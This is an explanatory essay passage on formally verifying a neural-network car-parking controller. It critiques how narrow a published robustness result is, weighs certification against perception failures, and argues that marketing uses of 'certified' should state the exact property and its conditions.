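Even careful researchers can claim more than their tests show. In *Robustness Verification of a Reinforcement Learning-based Agent for Automated Car Parking*, Bellotti, Berta and colleagues used the verification tool Marabou on a network that parks a simulated Audi from 61 laser readings. They report that the system produces no outputs that violate the experts' safety assumptions. But the tests without noise used only one recorded input in each of three scenarios, and for a single fixed input, running the network once gives the same answer as a proof. When they added random noise to the laser readings,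 the network produced a risky command in up to 11 per cent of cases for one of the constraints. They list proofs over ranges of inputs as future work.

Certifying a controller can also take time away from fixing more common causes of failure. Suppose a parking system fails once in 10,000 manoeuvres, and nine in ten of those failures come from perception. A perfect proof of the controller would, at best, reduce the failure rate to about one in 11,000. Many proofs for small networks take only a few minutes, so there is little reason to skip them. But if a proof takes weeks, the team might prevent more accidents by spending that time on the sensors.

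The narrow certificate seems worth having on balance, because the harm comes from describing it too broadly, and the certificate is useful without such a description. A manufacturer can limit the harm by always stating the property and its conditions when it uses the word "certified". "Certified to stay within 0.3 m of its planned path at up to 5 km/h, if the position estimate is correct and the road is not icy" is awkward in a brochure, but it gives a buyer far less reason to trust the car around pedestrians than "certified self-parking" does.
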